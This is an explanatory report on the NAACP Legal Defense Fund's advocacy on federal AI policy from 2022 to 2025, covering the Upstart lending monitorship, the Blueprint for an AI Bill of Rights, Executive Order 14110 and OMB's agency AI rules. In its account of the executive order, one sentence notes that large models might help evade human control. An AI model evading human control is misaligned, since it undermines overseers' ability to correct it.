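# The NAACP Legal Defense Fund on Federal AI Policy, 2022–2025

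## The Legal Defense Fund and the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, Inc. (LDF) is an American civil rights law organization. Thurgood Marshall, who later became the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, founded it in 1940 as part of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The two have been separate since 1957, though LDF kept "NAACP" in its name. Between 2022 and 2025, LDF was among the civil rights groups that pressed the federal government on artificial intelligence. It responded to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, to a 2023 executive order and the agency rules that followed, and to the Trump administration's reversal of those policies. Throughout, it focused on algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system contributes to unjustified different treatment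 of people, or unjustified impact on them, because of race or another protected trait.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) became involved with algorithms through its earlier civil rights litigation. One of its early Supreme Court victories, Shelley v. Kraemer (1948), stopped state courts from enforcing covenants that kept Black families out of white neighborhoods. Later cases dealt with hiring tests, segregated hospitals and police shootings. By the 2020s, employers, landlords, lenders and police departments were using software for parts of the same kinds of decisions. LDF's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), a letter to the White House budget office, argued that AI systems often "replicate and amplify" existing discrimination in housing, credit and employment. The next question for LDF's litigators was whether existing law covered these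 systems.

### The legal theory

American discrimination law recognizes two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a lender charges Black borrowers more because they are Black. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact is the more useful theory against software, such as a scoring model, because it requires no proof of intent and software has no motives to uncover.

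The disparate-impact theory goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), an LDF case on behalf of Black workers at a North Carolina power station. Duke Power had openly confined Black employees to its lowest-paid department. Once the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed that, the company required high school diplomas and general aptitude tests for better jobs. Black workers, most of whom had attended segregated and inferior schools, met these requirements far less often than white workers did, and the company could not show that either requirement measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act forbade such requirements whatever the employer's intent. Federal agencies used disparate impact in enforcement until a 2025 executive order directed them away from it.

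The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act prohibit discrimination in lending. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, explains how disparate treatment and disparate impact apply to a credit model. Under disparate treatment, a lender may not use race or a "close proxy" for race as a variable. A close proxy is usually a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it correlates with race. Disparate impact analysis has three steps. The first is to determine whether the model causes a disproportionate adverse impact on a protected group. If it does, the lender must show that the model serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the model is unlawful if there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice or model that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. In litigation,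 the plaintiff must prove that such an alternative exists.

Finding an alternative to a written aptitude test might take years of research, but a developer can search for a better version of a machine-learning model by retraining it with different settings or variables and comparing the results. Deciding how much accuracy a lender must give up for the better version is harder, and LDF's own lending case eventually stalled on that question.

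### The Upstart case

Upstart Network runs a lending platform, launched in 2014, that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans. The platform considers applicants' education alongside ordinary credit data. It did not use race as an input. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group for people with student debt, tested the platform with hypothetical borrowers and concluded that it charged otherwise similar people more because of the college they had attended.

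As the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) later described it, Upstart's algorithm sorted colleges into tiers by the average SAT and ACT scores of their incoming students, and a higher tier meant better loan terms. Students of color score lower on these tests on average, which LDF attributes to bias embedded in the tests, so colleges that enrolled many of them landed in lower tiers. Ninety-five percent of historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), which were founded to educate Black students under segregation, fell in the bottom rankings, and two reached the top tier. SBPC found that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, an HBCU, would pay nearly $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similarly situated graduate of New York University.

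Upstart's practice clearly resembled Duke Power's in Griggs, and in one respect it was cruder. Duke Power at least tested the individual worker, while a Howard graduate on Upstart's platform was assigned the average score of an entering class, whatever her own score had been. Still, the comparison of hypothetical borrowers shows only that the choice of school could change the price of a loan. It does not measure how Black applicants as a group fared.

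Upstart disputed SBPC's findings. Several Democratic senators had meanwhile written to lenders that used educational data, and Senator Warren's office published a review noting that regulators had long worried that judging borrowers by their school could lead to discrimination. In July 2020 LDF and SBPC sent Upstart a letter arguing that the algorithm likely violated both lending statutes. No lawsuit followed, and on December 1, 2020 the three parties signed an agreement appointing Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The firm was to test Upstart's model for adverse impact on protected groups and, where it found any, to look for less discriminatory alternatives that kept the model's predictive power.

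The monitor never tested the model that had produced the $3,499 gap, because Upstart changed it before testing began. Upstart dropped the SAT and ACT averages, grouped colleges by their graduates' average income instead, and adjusted the figures for what it called minority-serving institutions, meaning schools where at least 80 percent of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of such a school earned 10 percent more than the average for minority-serving institutions, the model would treat the school as 10 percent above average overall.

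Relman Colfax found no quantitative evidence that individual variables in the revised model acted as close proxies for race. But the firm cautioned that machine-learning models combine their inputs internally, and its method could not rule out that some of those combinations worked as proxies. It also found some differences in interest rates that disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none large enough to cross its threshold for further review. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) omitted these differences and said that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities", and an Upstart executive quoted there made the same claim. The monitor's findings neither confirm nor refute the original $3,499 figure, because the monitor used a different method on a different model and expressly took no position on SBPC's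 study.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, did find a racial disparity in approvals. It compared groups mainly through the adverse impact ratio, which divides a protected group's approval rate by that of the comparison group. If a model approved 50 percent of white applicants and 43 percent of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.86. Relman Colfax treated a ratio below 0.90 as showing a disparity large enough to matter in practice, a stricter threshold than the 0.80 rule of thumb in federal employment enforcement. The ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. In its second report, from November 2021, Relman Colfax cautioned that this did not by itself prove a violation, since the comparison did not account for differences in creditworthiness, but the result did require the monitor to search for alternatives. Upstart responded in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models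 after report finds race approval disparities* that such gaps are "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

The search found a model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. Upstart updated its system before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended a method for future models instead of recommending that model. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the one on how to decide when an alternative is good enough to adopt.

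Suppose the existing model scores 80.0 on some measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 79.5 to 80.5, and a fairer alternative scores 79.7. The alternative qualifies under the monitor's approach because its score falls within the existing model's uncertainty range. Upstart instead measured the gap between the two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that gap. Under that approach, the alternative could fail if the 0.3-point gap proved real, even if the gap didn't matter to the business.

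Upstart was strict because outside lenders and investors fund its loans and care a great deal about accurate predictions. The monitor, Relman Colfax, answered that developers tune an existing model to the same measure they later use to compare it with alternatives, so most alternatives will score slightly lower. A company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt one, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". Some evidence supported the monitor's view. One potential alternative was essentially indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default, though Upstart also predicts early repayment, and estimates of the effect on business were mixed. The monitor's argument seems better to us, at least as a description of what testing is for, but the monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, and the parties never asked a court to decide.

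The monitorship ended in that impasse on March 27, 2024. Upstart had also proposed a special lending program with lower rates for disadvantaged groups, which LDF, SBPC and the monitor declined to endorse. LDF's assistant counsel Ashok Chandran said the outcome showed "the need for additional regulatory guidance". Three years of unusually open cooperation by Upstart had improved the company's testing but had not resolved the central legal question. That is a fair argument for federal rules, and LDF had been making it in Washington since well before the monitorship ended.

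### The comment to the standards institute

In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published a proposal for identifying and managing bias in AI and invited public comments until September 10 (NIST, 2021). According to its own summary of its letter, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund thought the proposal paid too little attention to history and law. It asked NIST to address the history of racial bias in technology and to send staff to visit affected communities. It also wanted the agency to state unequivocally that algorithmic discrimination is unlawful and that developers have legal duties throughout the life of a system.

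LDF's most far-reaching request was that NIST widen "Reject Development", its term for the point at which a developer should abandon a system before building it, to cover technologies that may cause discriminatory harm, especially when used by police. This goes beyond anything in the Upstart agreement. Testing a credit model assumes that some version of it should exist, while LDF was proposing that certain police tools might not be acceptable in any form. LDF also signed a joint letter to NIST that the National Fair Housing Alliance (2021) published with many other organizations, but it made this request in its own separate comment.

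### What the Blueprint contained

The White House released its own framework on October 4, 2022, after a year of public consultation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) covers any automated system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The definition is broad enough to take in simple software as well as machine learning. The office set out five principles:

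1. Safe and effective systems. Developers should consult affected communities, test before deployment and monitor afterwards, and should be prepared not to deploy at all.
2. Protection from algorithmic discrimination. Developers and users should check for disparities before and after release, guard against proxies for protected traits, and publish the results whenever possible.
3. Data privacy. Systems should collect only the data they need, and people should have a say in its use.
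4. Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
5. Human alternatives. People should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and to reach a person who can correct a mistake.

Much of the second principle would have been familiar to LDF. The office defined algorithmic discrimination to include both unjustified treatment and unjustified impacts. It advised developers to compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact, which is effectively the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Its examples include a loan system that was much more likely to charge HBCU graduates higher prices to refinance a student loan. The company is unnamed but appears to be Upstart. If so, the office presented the finding as established, although the company disputed it and the monitor had declined to judge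 it.

The office was more cautious about calling algorithmic discrimination illegal than LDF had asked NIST to be. It wrote in the Blueprint that such discrimination "may violate legal protections" depending on the circumstances. The Blueprint's larger weakness was that it had no legal force. A disclaimer on its second page describes it as "non-binding" and states that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". It created no right that anyone could enforce in court, so its release in October 2022 gave a rejected loan applicant, for example, no new legal claims.

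### LDF's response and the exemptions

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund responded the same day with *LDF Issues Statement on Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2022), in which its policy director, Lisa Cylar Barrett, applauded the administration and called the Blueprint "important progress". She praised it for recognizing a right to be free from algorithmic bias, for reaffirming that civil rights laws apply to automated systems, and for calling for bias testing at every stage. She also welcomed the public's chance to be informed and to opt out, a slightly generous reading because the opt-out applies only where appropriate.

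She objected that the exemptions suggested AI used by law enforcement and for national security "need not be subjected to the same principles". She said these uses were among the most worrying and were especially dangerous for Black and Brown communities.

The Blueprint's text mostly supports her claim, though not evenly. The disclaimer states that the principles do not "prohibit or limit any lawful activity of a government agency", and it names law enforcement, national security and intelligence. It allows police to withhold or adjust notice to protect their sources and methods. It comes close to fully exempting national security and defense, for which it points to separate safeguards in existing policies that the Blueprint may inform "where feasible".

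The White House's *Examples of Automated Systems*, the Blueprint's list of technologies that the principles should cover, includes predictive policing, criminal risk assessments, license plate readers and real-time facial recognition. The Blueprint's main text also discusses an algorithm that kept sending police back to the neighborhoods they already patrolled. Elsewhere, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that law enforcement might need to protect civil rights through "alternate mechanisms" consistent with the principles, and that agencies remained subject to existing oversight. The Blueprint therefore covered police tools but gave police departments a reason to depart from any principle they found inconvenient, which roughly fits Barrett's word "suggest."

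The exemption took away no enforceable protection, since the Blueprint was non-binding, but it mattered because officials who later turned the principles into rules could have copied the exceptions too. The ACLU also wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs", and Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* called the treatment of law enforcement a missed opportunity. The collection of endorsements that the White House (2022) published two weeks later quoted praise from LDF and the ACLU but left out their objections and Brookings' criticism.

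Some critics rejected the approach itself. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2022), a New York privacy and civil rights group, argued in a press release that the Blueprint legitimized police surveillance by setting terms for it. "We don't need a blueprint, we need bans," said the group's director, Albert Fox Cahn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* (2022) warned instead that some of the recommendations could do damage if policymakers turned them into rules. WRAL TechWire reported that the Chamber, a business lobby, preferred voluntary frameworks based on risk.

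LDF wanted the recommendations turned into rules. Barrett called on the administration to embed the principles in the policies and practices of federal agencies, including law enforcement and national security agencies, and in their agreements with contractors. Contractors mattered because a risk score bought from a vendor affects people just as much as one an agency writes itself. The administration acted quickly on part of this demand. In February 2023 President Biden signed an order requiring agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination, which Data & Society's *Impacts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023) lists among the Blueprint's effects. Detailed requirements for the government's own AI did not come until 2024.

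## The 2023 executive order and the Fund's call for bans

On July 21, 2023, President Biden appeared at the White House with executives from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Meta and Inflection AI as his administration announced voluntary commitments from several AI companies. The administration also said it was preparing an executive order on AI. In an opinion article for The Hill, *To 'keep Americans safe,' Biden's AI executive order must ban these practices*, two LDF staff members explained what they wanted from the order. The phrase "keep Americans safe" came from the administration.

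Puneet Cheema managed LDF's Justice in Safety Project, and Amalea Smirniotopoulos was its senior policy counsel. Their co-author, Brian J. Chen, was policy director at the research institute Data & Society. The article's exact publication date is uncertain, but it appeared between the July 21 announcement and Biden's signing of the order on October 30. The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, treats such articles as their contributors' own views, so this was not a formal LDF position. However, the article extends LDF's 2021 proposal to NIST that developers abandon some police tools before building them.

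### The proposed bans

The Fund suggested starting from the Blueprint and making its principles enforceable, but it also called for bans. The first would have stopped the federal government from buying, using or funding predictive policing, facial recognition, risk assessments and algorithmic sentencing. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Risk assessments estimate, for example, the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offense. The proposed ban on funding probably mattered most, because a president cannot order a city police department to stop using a product but can try to keep federal grants from paying for it.

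The second ban would have stopped federal agencies, contractors and grantees from using algorithms to supervise workers or to set their pay, promotions and conditions of employment. The paper cited Amazon, whose cameras in delivery vans record whether drivers drink coffee at the wheel and how often they buckle their seatbelts. An algorithm uses the data to rate drivers, and the ratings ultimately affect their pay. The paper argued that such systems often produce low, unpredictable wages, and that the harm falls disproportionately on workers of color, who are overrepresented in low-wage jobs with easily measured tasks.

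This second proposal is very broad for the evidence behind it. Federal contractors and grantees include universities and hospitals as well as defense companies, and the Fund did not explain why narrower limits, such as one on camera-based pay, would be inadequate.

Other groups asked for less. In Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023), five research and advocacy organizations urged Biden to push companies to test for discrimination and search for less discriminatory alternatives. LDF's monitor had used the same approach with Upstart. The signatories cited research that found an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. LDF did not sign the letter. Data & Society signed it while its own policy director was calling for bans in The Hill. The two positions are compatible if testing suits some uses of AI but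 not others.

### Why better accuracy would not be enough

Testing works reasonably well for a loan model because the lender eventually learns who repaid. But police never learn about all the crime in a city, only what people report and what officers find, and officers find more where they look more. According to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), people reported only 41.5 percent of violent crimes to police in 2022.

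The NAACP Legal Defense Fund warned of a "feedback loop" in police technology in *LDF Comment on Proposed OMB AI Memorandum* (2023). Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and record 20 offenses there against 10 in the second. A model trained on those records will rate the first neighborhood as twice as risky. If commanders respond by moving patrols to the first neighborhood, officers might record 25 offenses there the next month and 5 in the second. The forecast will look accurate, and the next one will rate the first neighborhood as even riskier. Making the model more accurate would only improve its predictions of police records, which don't show that the two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug dealing.

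The article in The Hill also makes an argument that does not depend on data. Even a correct forecast leads to a response by police and courts, which the article says have a structural bias against Black people. It says technical fixes "cannot begin to address" that bias and that the government should deal with the root causes of violence instead. Better software could not answer this argument. But the argument applies equally to a police department that has no software, so it is about policing more than about AI.

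Facial recognition is a harder case for the Fund. Its main example was Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman whom Detroit police falsely arrested for carjacking after using the technology. The Fund counted at least six Black people who had reported being falsely accused because of facial recognition, and the Department of Justice later counted seven mistaken arrests, almost all of Black people. These cases are failures of accuracy, which can improve. The department found that some developers had made significant progress in five years on reducing racial gaps in performance. However, the government's tests mostly used clear photographs taken at close range, while police often have only dim or distant surveillance footage.

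The Fund would have had a stronger case if it had also discussed whose photographs police search. Police often compare a suspect's image with a collection of arrest photographs, and the FBI's system covers more than 67 million. Only people in the collection can turn up as false matches. If police have arrested Black people disproportionately, innocent Black people will bear more of the risk even when the algorithm errs equally often for every race.

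### The case for regulated use

The main difficulty with banning risk assessments is that judges must still decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Without a score, they rely on experience, intuition and often the defendant's arrest record, so biased policing affects those decisions too. The Department of Justice reported that well-designed tools can predict outcomes better than human judgment alone, and that better predictions could keep people who are unlikely to reoffend out of detention. Outsiders can also inspect a published formula, which they can't do with a judge's intuition. Federal prisons use a risk tool, PATTERN, to help decide who is eligible to earn time toward release, and the Fund's proposed ban would apparently have covered it.

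The authors acknowledged the claim that algorithms are at least less biased than people. They replied that algorithms learn from biased data, which is true but doesn't settle whether judges do better without them.

The evidence for the tools is mixed, though. In one state's comparison of several pretrial tools, between about a sixth and a quarter of people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offense.

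Testing for fairness has limits as well. Suppose police rearrest 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60 percent of those flagged in each group are rearrested. By that measure, the tool treats the groups equally. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who were not rearrested (40 percent), compared with 8 of 80 in the second (10 percent). Researchers have shown that, under realistic assumptions, a tool can't always equalize several such measures at once. If heavier policing caused part of the first group's higher rearrest rate, the tool's scores will reflect that too.

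The argument for a ban is strongest for predictive policing systems trained on stops and arrests, because testing a model against police records cannot reveal errors in those records. It is weaker for risk assessments, whose merits depend largely on how judges would decide without them. Regulation also works only if agencies can follow the rules, and the Department of Justice conceded that smaller agencies might not be able to carry out all of its recommendations.

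### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with eight principles. The first is that AI must be "safe and secure", and the fourth commits the administration to "equity and civil rights".

As part of the order's safety provisions, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law presidents have used in wartime and during the pandemic, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

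Developers had to report their training plans and who possessed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. They also had to report their security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behavior. Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

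In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) said that companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used". But the order's reporting provisions gave officials only information, with no power to block a release.

They also did not affect the tools that the LDF lawyers wanted banned. Most AI in criminal justice still consists of conventional statistics, as the Department of Justice noted, and a regression model that scores defendants needs far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

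The two sides used "safety" differently. In the order, it mainly meant that AI systems work reliably and can't be used to cause large-scale harm. Members of the U.S. Senate (2024) later said its provisions on weapons and cyberattacks reflected concern over "catastrophic risk". Cheema, Chen and Smirniotopoulos were concerned with people's safety from wrongful arrest, excessive policing and harmful working conditions, and argued that predictive tools make communities "less safe". The meanings overlapped a little, since the order's definition of red-teaming includes looking for discriminatory outputs. Their article does not discuss catastrophic risk from advanced AI, so it is not evidence of LDF's views on that risk.

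Biden dealt with civil rights separately, in section 7, mostly through meetings, plans and guidance:

- The Attorney General had to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days to discuss algorithmic discrimination.
- The health department had to publish a plan for states' use of algorithms in public benefits, covering notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a person.
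- The housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening and on algorithms that target housing advertisements.
- The Labor Department had a year to issue guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI.

Biden's 2023 executive order only "encouraged" the regulators of mortgage finance and consumer lending to consider requiring bias checks on lending models. The wording was probably softer because the order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators.

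Section 7 is a little stronger than it looks beside the reporting duties. Landlords, lenders and employers already had enforceable duties under civil rights law, and guidance can make those duties easier to enforce. The order also required binding rules for agencies' own use of AI, and the White House budget office finished them in 2024.

The authors got part of what they wanted on labor policy. They had asked for guidance on how algorithmic management might conflict with worker protections. Biden told the Labor Department to publish best practices for employers and to make clear that employers who monitor workers with AI must still pay them for all hours worked. But he did not prohibit agencies or contractors from managing workers by algorithm.

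### The criminal justice study

Biden ordered the Attorney General to report within 365 days on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, risk assessment, police surveillance and predictive policing, among other uses. The list covered nearly everything in the Fund's first proposed ban. The report was to recommend safeguards and "appropriate use limits", but also to identify where AI could "enhance law enforcement efficiency and accuracy". It could therefore recommend strict limits on particular tools, but it was unlikely to produce a general ban.

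Justice Department officials met with police, companies, researchers and civil society groups in 2024. That June, a National Academies workshop held partly in response to the order, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), examined systems that target places and those that target individuals. The department issued its final report on December 3.

The Department of Justice agreed with much of the LDF lawyers' analysis of the problem. It described the feedback loop in detail and noted that many programs that predicted who would be involved in violence had ended by the late 2010s, after concerns about effectiveness, bias and civil rights. Still, it concluded that AI could make criminal justice "more effective, equitable, and efficient" and recommended conditions for using both predictive policing and risk assessments.

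For predictive policing, the department advised agencies to agree on goals with the community, consider alternatives without AI and arrange independent audits. It also suggested filtering out data that police had generated by acting on earlier predictions. In the example of the two neighborhoods, police would discard the five extra offenses they recorded only because the model's predictions had brought more officers there. This would address the feedback loop directly, but police would have to work out which five offenses to discard. The filter also wouldn't correct the first month's records, which were already skewed.

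The conditions for risk assessments were stricter. Agencies should use a tool only if its expected benefits "clearly outweigh the risks", and only after testing it on the local population. They should not use one whose workings are a trade secret. An agency that followed this advice might well give up some of its tools, but the advice did not bind local police or courts. President Trump revoked the order seven weeks after the report appeared. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* later reported that the department's list of AI uses had grown by 31 percent in a year.

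### LDF's response to the order

A search found no LDF statement on the order's release. The NAACP (2023) applauded the administration's commitment to equity, and its president, Derrick Johnson, attended the signing, but the NAACP does not speak for LDF. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed the order and called for more action on harmful police uses of AI. Fight for the Future (2023), a digital rights group, said it was "unclear" whether the order would make anyone safer, particularly where law enforcement was concerned.

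LDF commented five weeks later, on December 5, mostly on the draft rules for federal agencies. It commended the administration for its efforts against algorithmic bias, but objected that the Justice Department had given grants for predictive policing "with little to no tracking". LDF's lawyers had asked Biden that summer to prohibit this kind of funding. Now LDF was commenting on rules that would let agencies keep using such tools, and it praised the draft for including law enforcement.

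## Rules for federal agencies: the Fund's comment and the 2024 memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies. It published draft rules for agencies' own use of AI on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order, and took comments until December 5. LDF sent its 18-page comment on the last day. OMB received 208 submissions and issued the final memo, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. LDF's praise and criticism therefore concern the draft, and OMB changed some of the passages LDF had commented on before agencies had to follow them.

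### The draft

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed both versions. The draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023), covered new and existing AI that agencies built, used or bought. Its strictest requirements applied to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Rights-impacting AI meant systems whose output served as "a basis" for decisions that significantly affected people's civil rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Safety-impacting AI meant systems that could affect life, health, the environment, infrastructure or other safety interests.

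OMB also listed uses it presumed to belong in each category. The rights list included crime forecasting, facial matching, license plate readers, bail decisions, tenant screening, mortgage underwriting, hiring and eligibility for benefits. The safety list included dams, power grids and the security of government buildings. Every agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who could remove a listed system from its category after documenting a risk assessment but had to tell OMB within 30 days.

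Systems in either category had to meet a set of minimum practices. Suppose an agency used a model to score applications for farm loans. It would have had to:

- write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data;
- test the model in realistic conditions and have officials who had not built it review the results;
- monitor it, review it at least once a year, train the staff who used it and describe it in a public inventory of the agency's AI.

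Lending was on the rights list, so the agency would also have had to check whether the model relied on race or a proxy for race, test for disparities between groups and consult the people affected. It would have had to tell applicants when the model meaningfully influenced a decision about them, let them appeal to a person and, where practicable, let them opt out. If the agency had not done all this by August 1, 2024, it would have had to stop using the model. The Blueprint had recommended many of these steps, and LDF welcomed the prospect of "binding policy requirements".

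The rules had considerable exceptions. They did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. Agencies could skip the practices for research or when evaluating a product they might buy, and they could ask OMB for more time to comply. A Chief AI Officer could also waive one or more practices for a system, in writing, if compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver lasted as long as the agency used the system.

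### LDF's main requests

The draft required agencies to stop using a system if its risks exceeded "an acceptable level" and they could not practicably reduce them, but OMB did not define acceptable. The Legal Defense Fund (2023) wanted OMB to state that no amount of algorithmic discrimination was acceptable. It argued that the federal government should set an example for states and companies and should treat existing civil rights law as a minimum. This demand would still allow disparities that an agency could justify, because OMB's definition of algorithmic discrimination covers only "unjustified" differences.

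LDF also asked OMB to state explicitly that agencies may collect and use racial data to test for bias. An agency can't compare results for Black and white applicants unless it knows, or can estimate, their race. The draft required such comparisons, but it also required agencies to stop using information about protected groups if relying on it led to discrimination. A cautious agency lawyer could have read the second requirement as a reason to avoid racial data entirely. LDF wanted similar reassurance for AI that widens opportunity, such as a loan model that considers more kinds of evidence. It noted that the mortgage company Fannie Mae had begun to consider rent payments, which could help borrowers with little credit history.

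The request on less discriminatory alternatives raised the question that would leave LDF's monitorship of Upstart at an impasse a few months later. LDF thought agencies should have to adopt such alternatives even if they cost materially more or performed slightly worse. Suppose one model sorts 90 percent of applications correctly and approves eligible Black applicants 8 percentage points less often than eligible white applicants. Another sorts 89 percent correctly, with a gap of 3 points. LDF would have required the agency to use the second. But it did not define "slightly", so an agency whose fairer model sorted only 85 percent correctly would have had to guess whether the requirement applied.

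The draft did not cover AI that states and cities ran with federal money. LDF argued that the government should not fund systems it could not use itself, and pointed to the Justice Department's poorly tracked grants for predictive policing. As a fallback, LDF suggested guidance for recipients of federal money. It also wanted purchased systems to meet the same standards as systems that agencies built. The draft already covered purchased systems, so LDF was mostly asking for the duty to be made explicit.

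Much of the draft depended on the Chief AI Officers, who were to promote AI's benefits as well as manage its risks. LDF wanted them to have civil rights expertise and did not want them to grant waivers alone. It called the waiver provision a "significant loophole" and proposed that waivers last for a limited period, such as one year, and require consent from the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the agency's own civil rights officers. A waiver could not have made discrimination legal, because OMB's practices supplemented existing law. But there was good reason to require a second opinion, since an agency with a waiver could have skipped the test that would have revealed the discrimination.

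Finally, the draft allowed agencies to leave sensitive law enforcement information out of their public inventories. LDF asked OMB to tighten this language "lest the exceptions swallow the rule", since police tools can do some of the most serious harm. It wanted agencies to disclose their police systems and to publish the impact assessments and test results for every covered system. The case for disclosing the systems is stronger, because a suspect learns little from the fact that an agency uses facial recognition but could learn something useful from tests showing when it fails.

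### Safety systems and human alternatives

OMB required tests for racial disparities, individual notices and appeals only for rights-impacting AI. LDF wanted them for safety-impacting AI as well, because several uses on the safety list could seriously affect people's rights. For example, a weapons scanner at the entrance to a federal office building was on the safety list as a security system, so the agency had to test whether it worked. The agency did not have to test whether the scanner wrongly flagged Black visitors more often than white visitors, unless officials decided that it also affected rights.

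The request is awkward, though, when applied to the whole safety list. Software that controls a dam makes no decisions about individuals, so there is nobody to notify and nothing to appeal. LDF also proposed a narrower alternative, which was to apply the rights rules to any technology that could fit both categories. That would cover the scanner but not the dam software, and it seems the better proposal.

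The draft devoted a whole section to adopting AI, and LDF objected to this emphasis too. It wanted agencies to evaluate whether a tool would "actually add value compared to a human alternative" before adopting it. Most of the minimum practices concern how to use AI responsibly, but this request would have made agencies first establish that they needed it. The comparison could still favor AI, for example if an agency found that its caseworkers made more mistakes than the software.

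### What OMB adopted

Young (2024) issued the final memo under the same title as the draft.

| LDF's request | Draft, November 2023 | Final memo, March 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare no level of algorithmic discrimination acceptable | "Acceptable level" of risk, undefined | Phrase kept | Not adopted |
| State that agencies may collect and use racial data to test for bias | Tests required; collection not addressed | Tests required; order to stop using protected-group data removed; collection not addressed | Partly adopted |
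| Require less discriminatory alternatives despite some cost or loss of performance | No such duty | No such duty | Not adopted |
| Cover federal grants | Not covered | Agencies encouraged to consider the practices when setting grant criteria | Partly adopted |
| Cover purchased systems | Covered | Covered; contract terms only recommended | Adopted (already in draft) |
| Require civil rights expertise for Chief AI Officers | Not required | Not required; officers must work with civil rights officials | Not adopted |
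| Disclose police systems | Exception for sensitive information | Exception kept; totals published for uses left out of inventories | Partly adopted |
| Limit waivers to one year, with Civil Rights Division approval | No time limit or outside approval | Yearly certification and public summaries; no outside approval | Partly adopted |
| Stop repeated extensions | "Limited and defined duration" | One year at most, no renewals | Adopted |
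| Apply rights safeguards to safety-impacting AI | Rights-impacting AI only | Rights-impacting AI only; medical uses on both lists | Not adopted |
| Compare AI with a human alternative | Show that AI is "a good fit" where benefits can't be measured | Show that AI is "better suited" than alternatives where benefits can't be measured | Partly adopted |

Some of the partial successes are small. Under LDF's proposal, a waiver for a facial recognition tool would have expired after a year unless the Civil Rights Division agreed to a new one. In the final version, the Chief AI Officer who granted the waiver could certify each year that it was still valid. The public would at least see a summary of the reasons, to the extent that law and government policy allowed.

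OMB explained many of its choices in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its response to the comments. It declined to set detailed qualifications for Chief AI Officers because agencies differ so much in size and mission. It left out grants because the relevant statutes and Biden's order concerned agencies' own use of AI. It rejected broader disclosure because existing laws and policies limited what agencies could publish. Some commenters wanted agencies to collect more racial data and others feared the privacy risks, so OMB focused on data that agencies could already readily obtain. An agency without such data would struggle to carry out the required tests.

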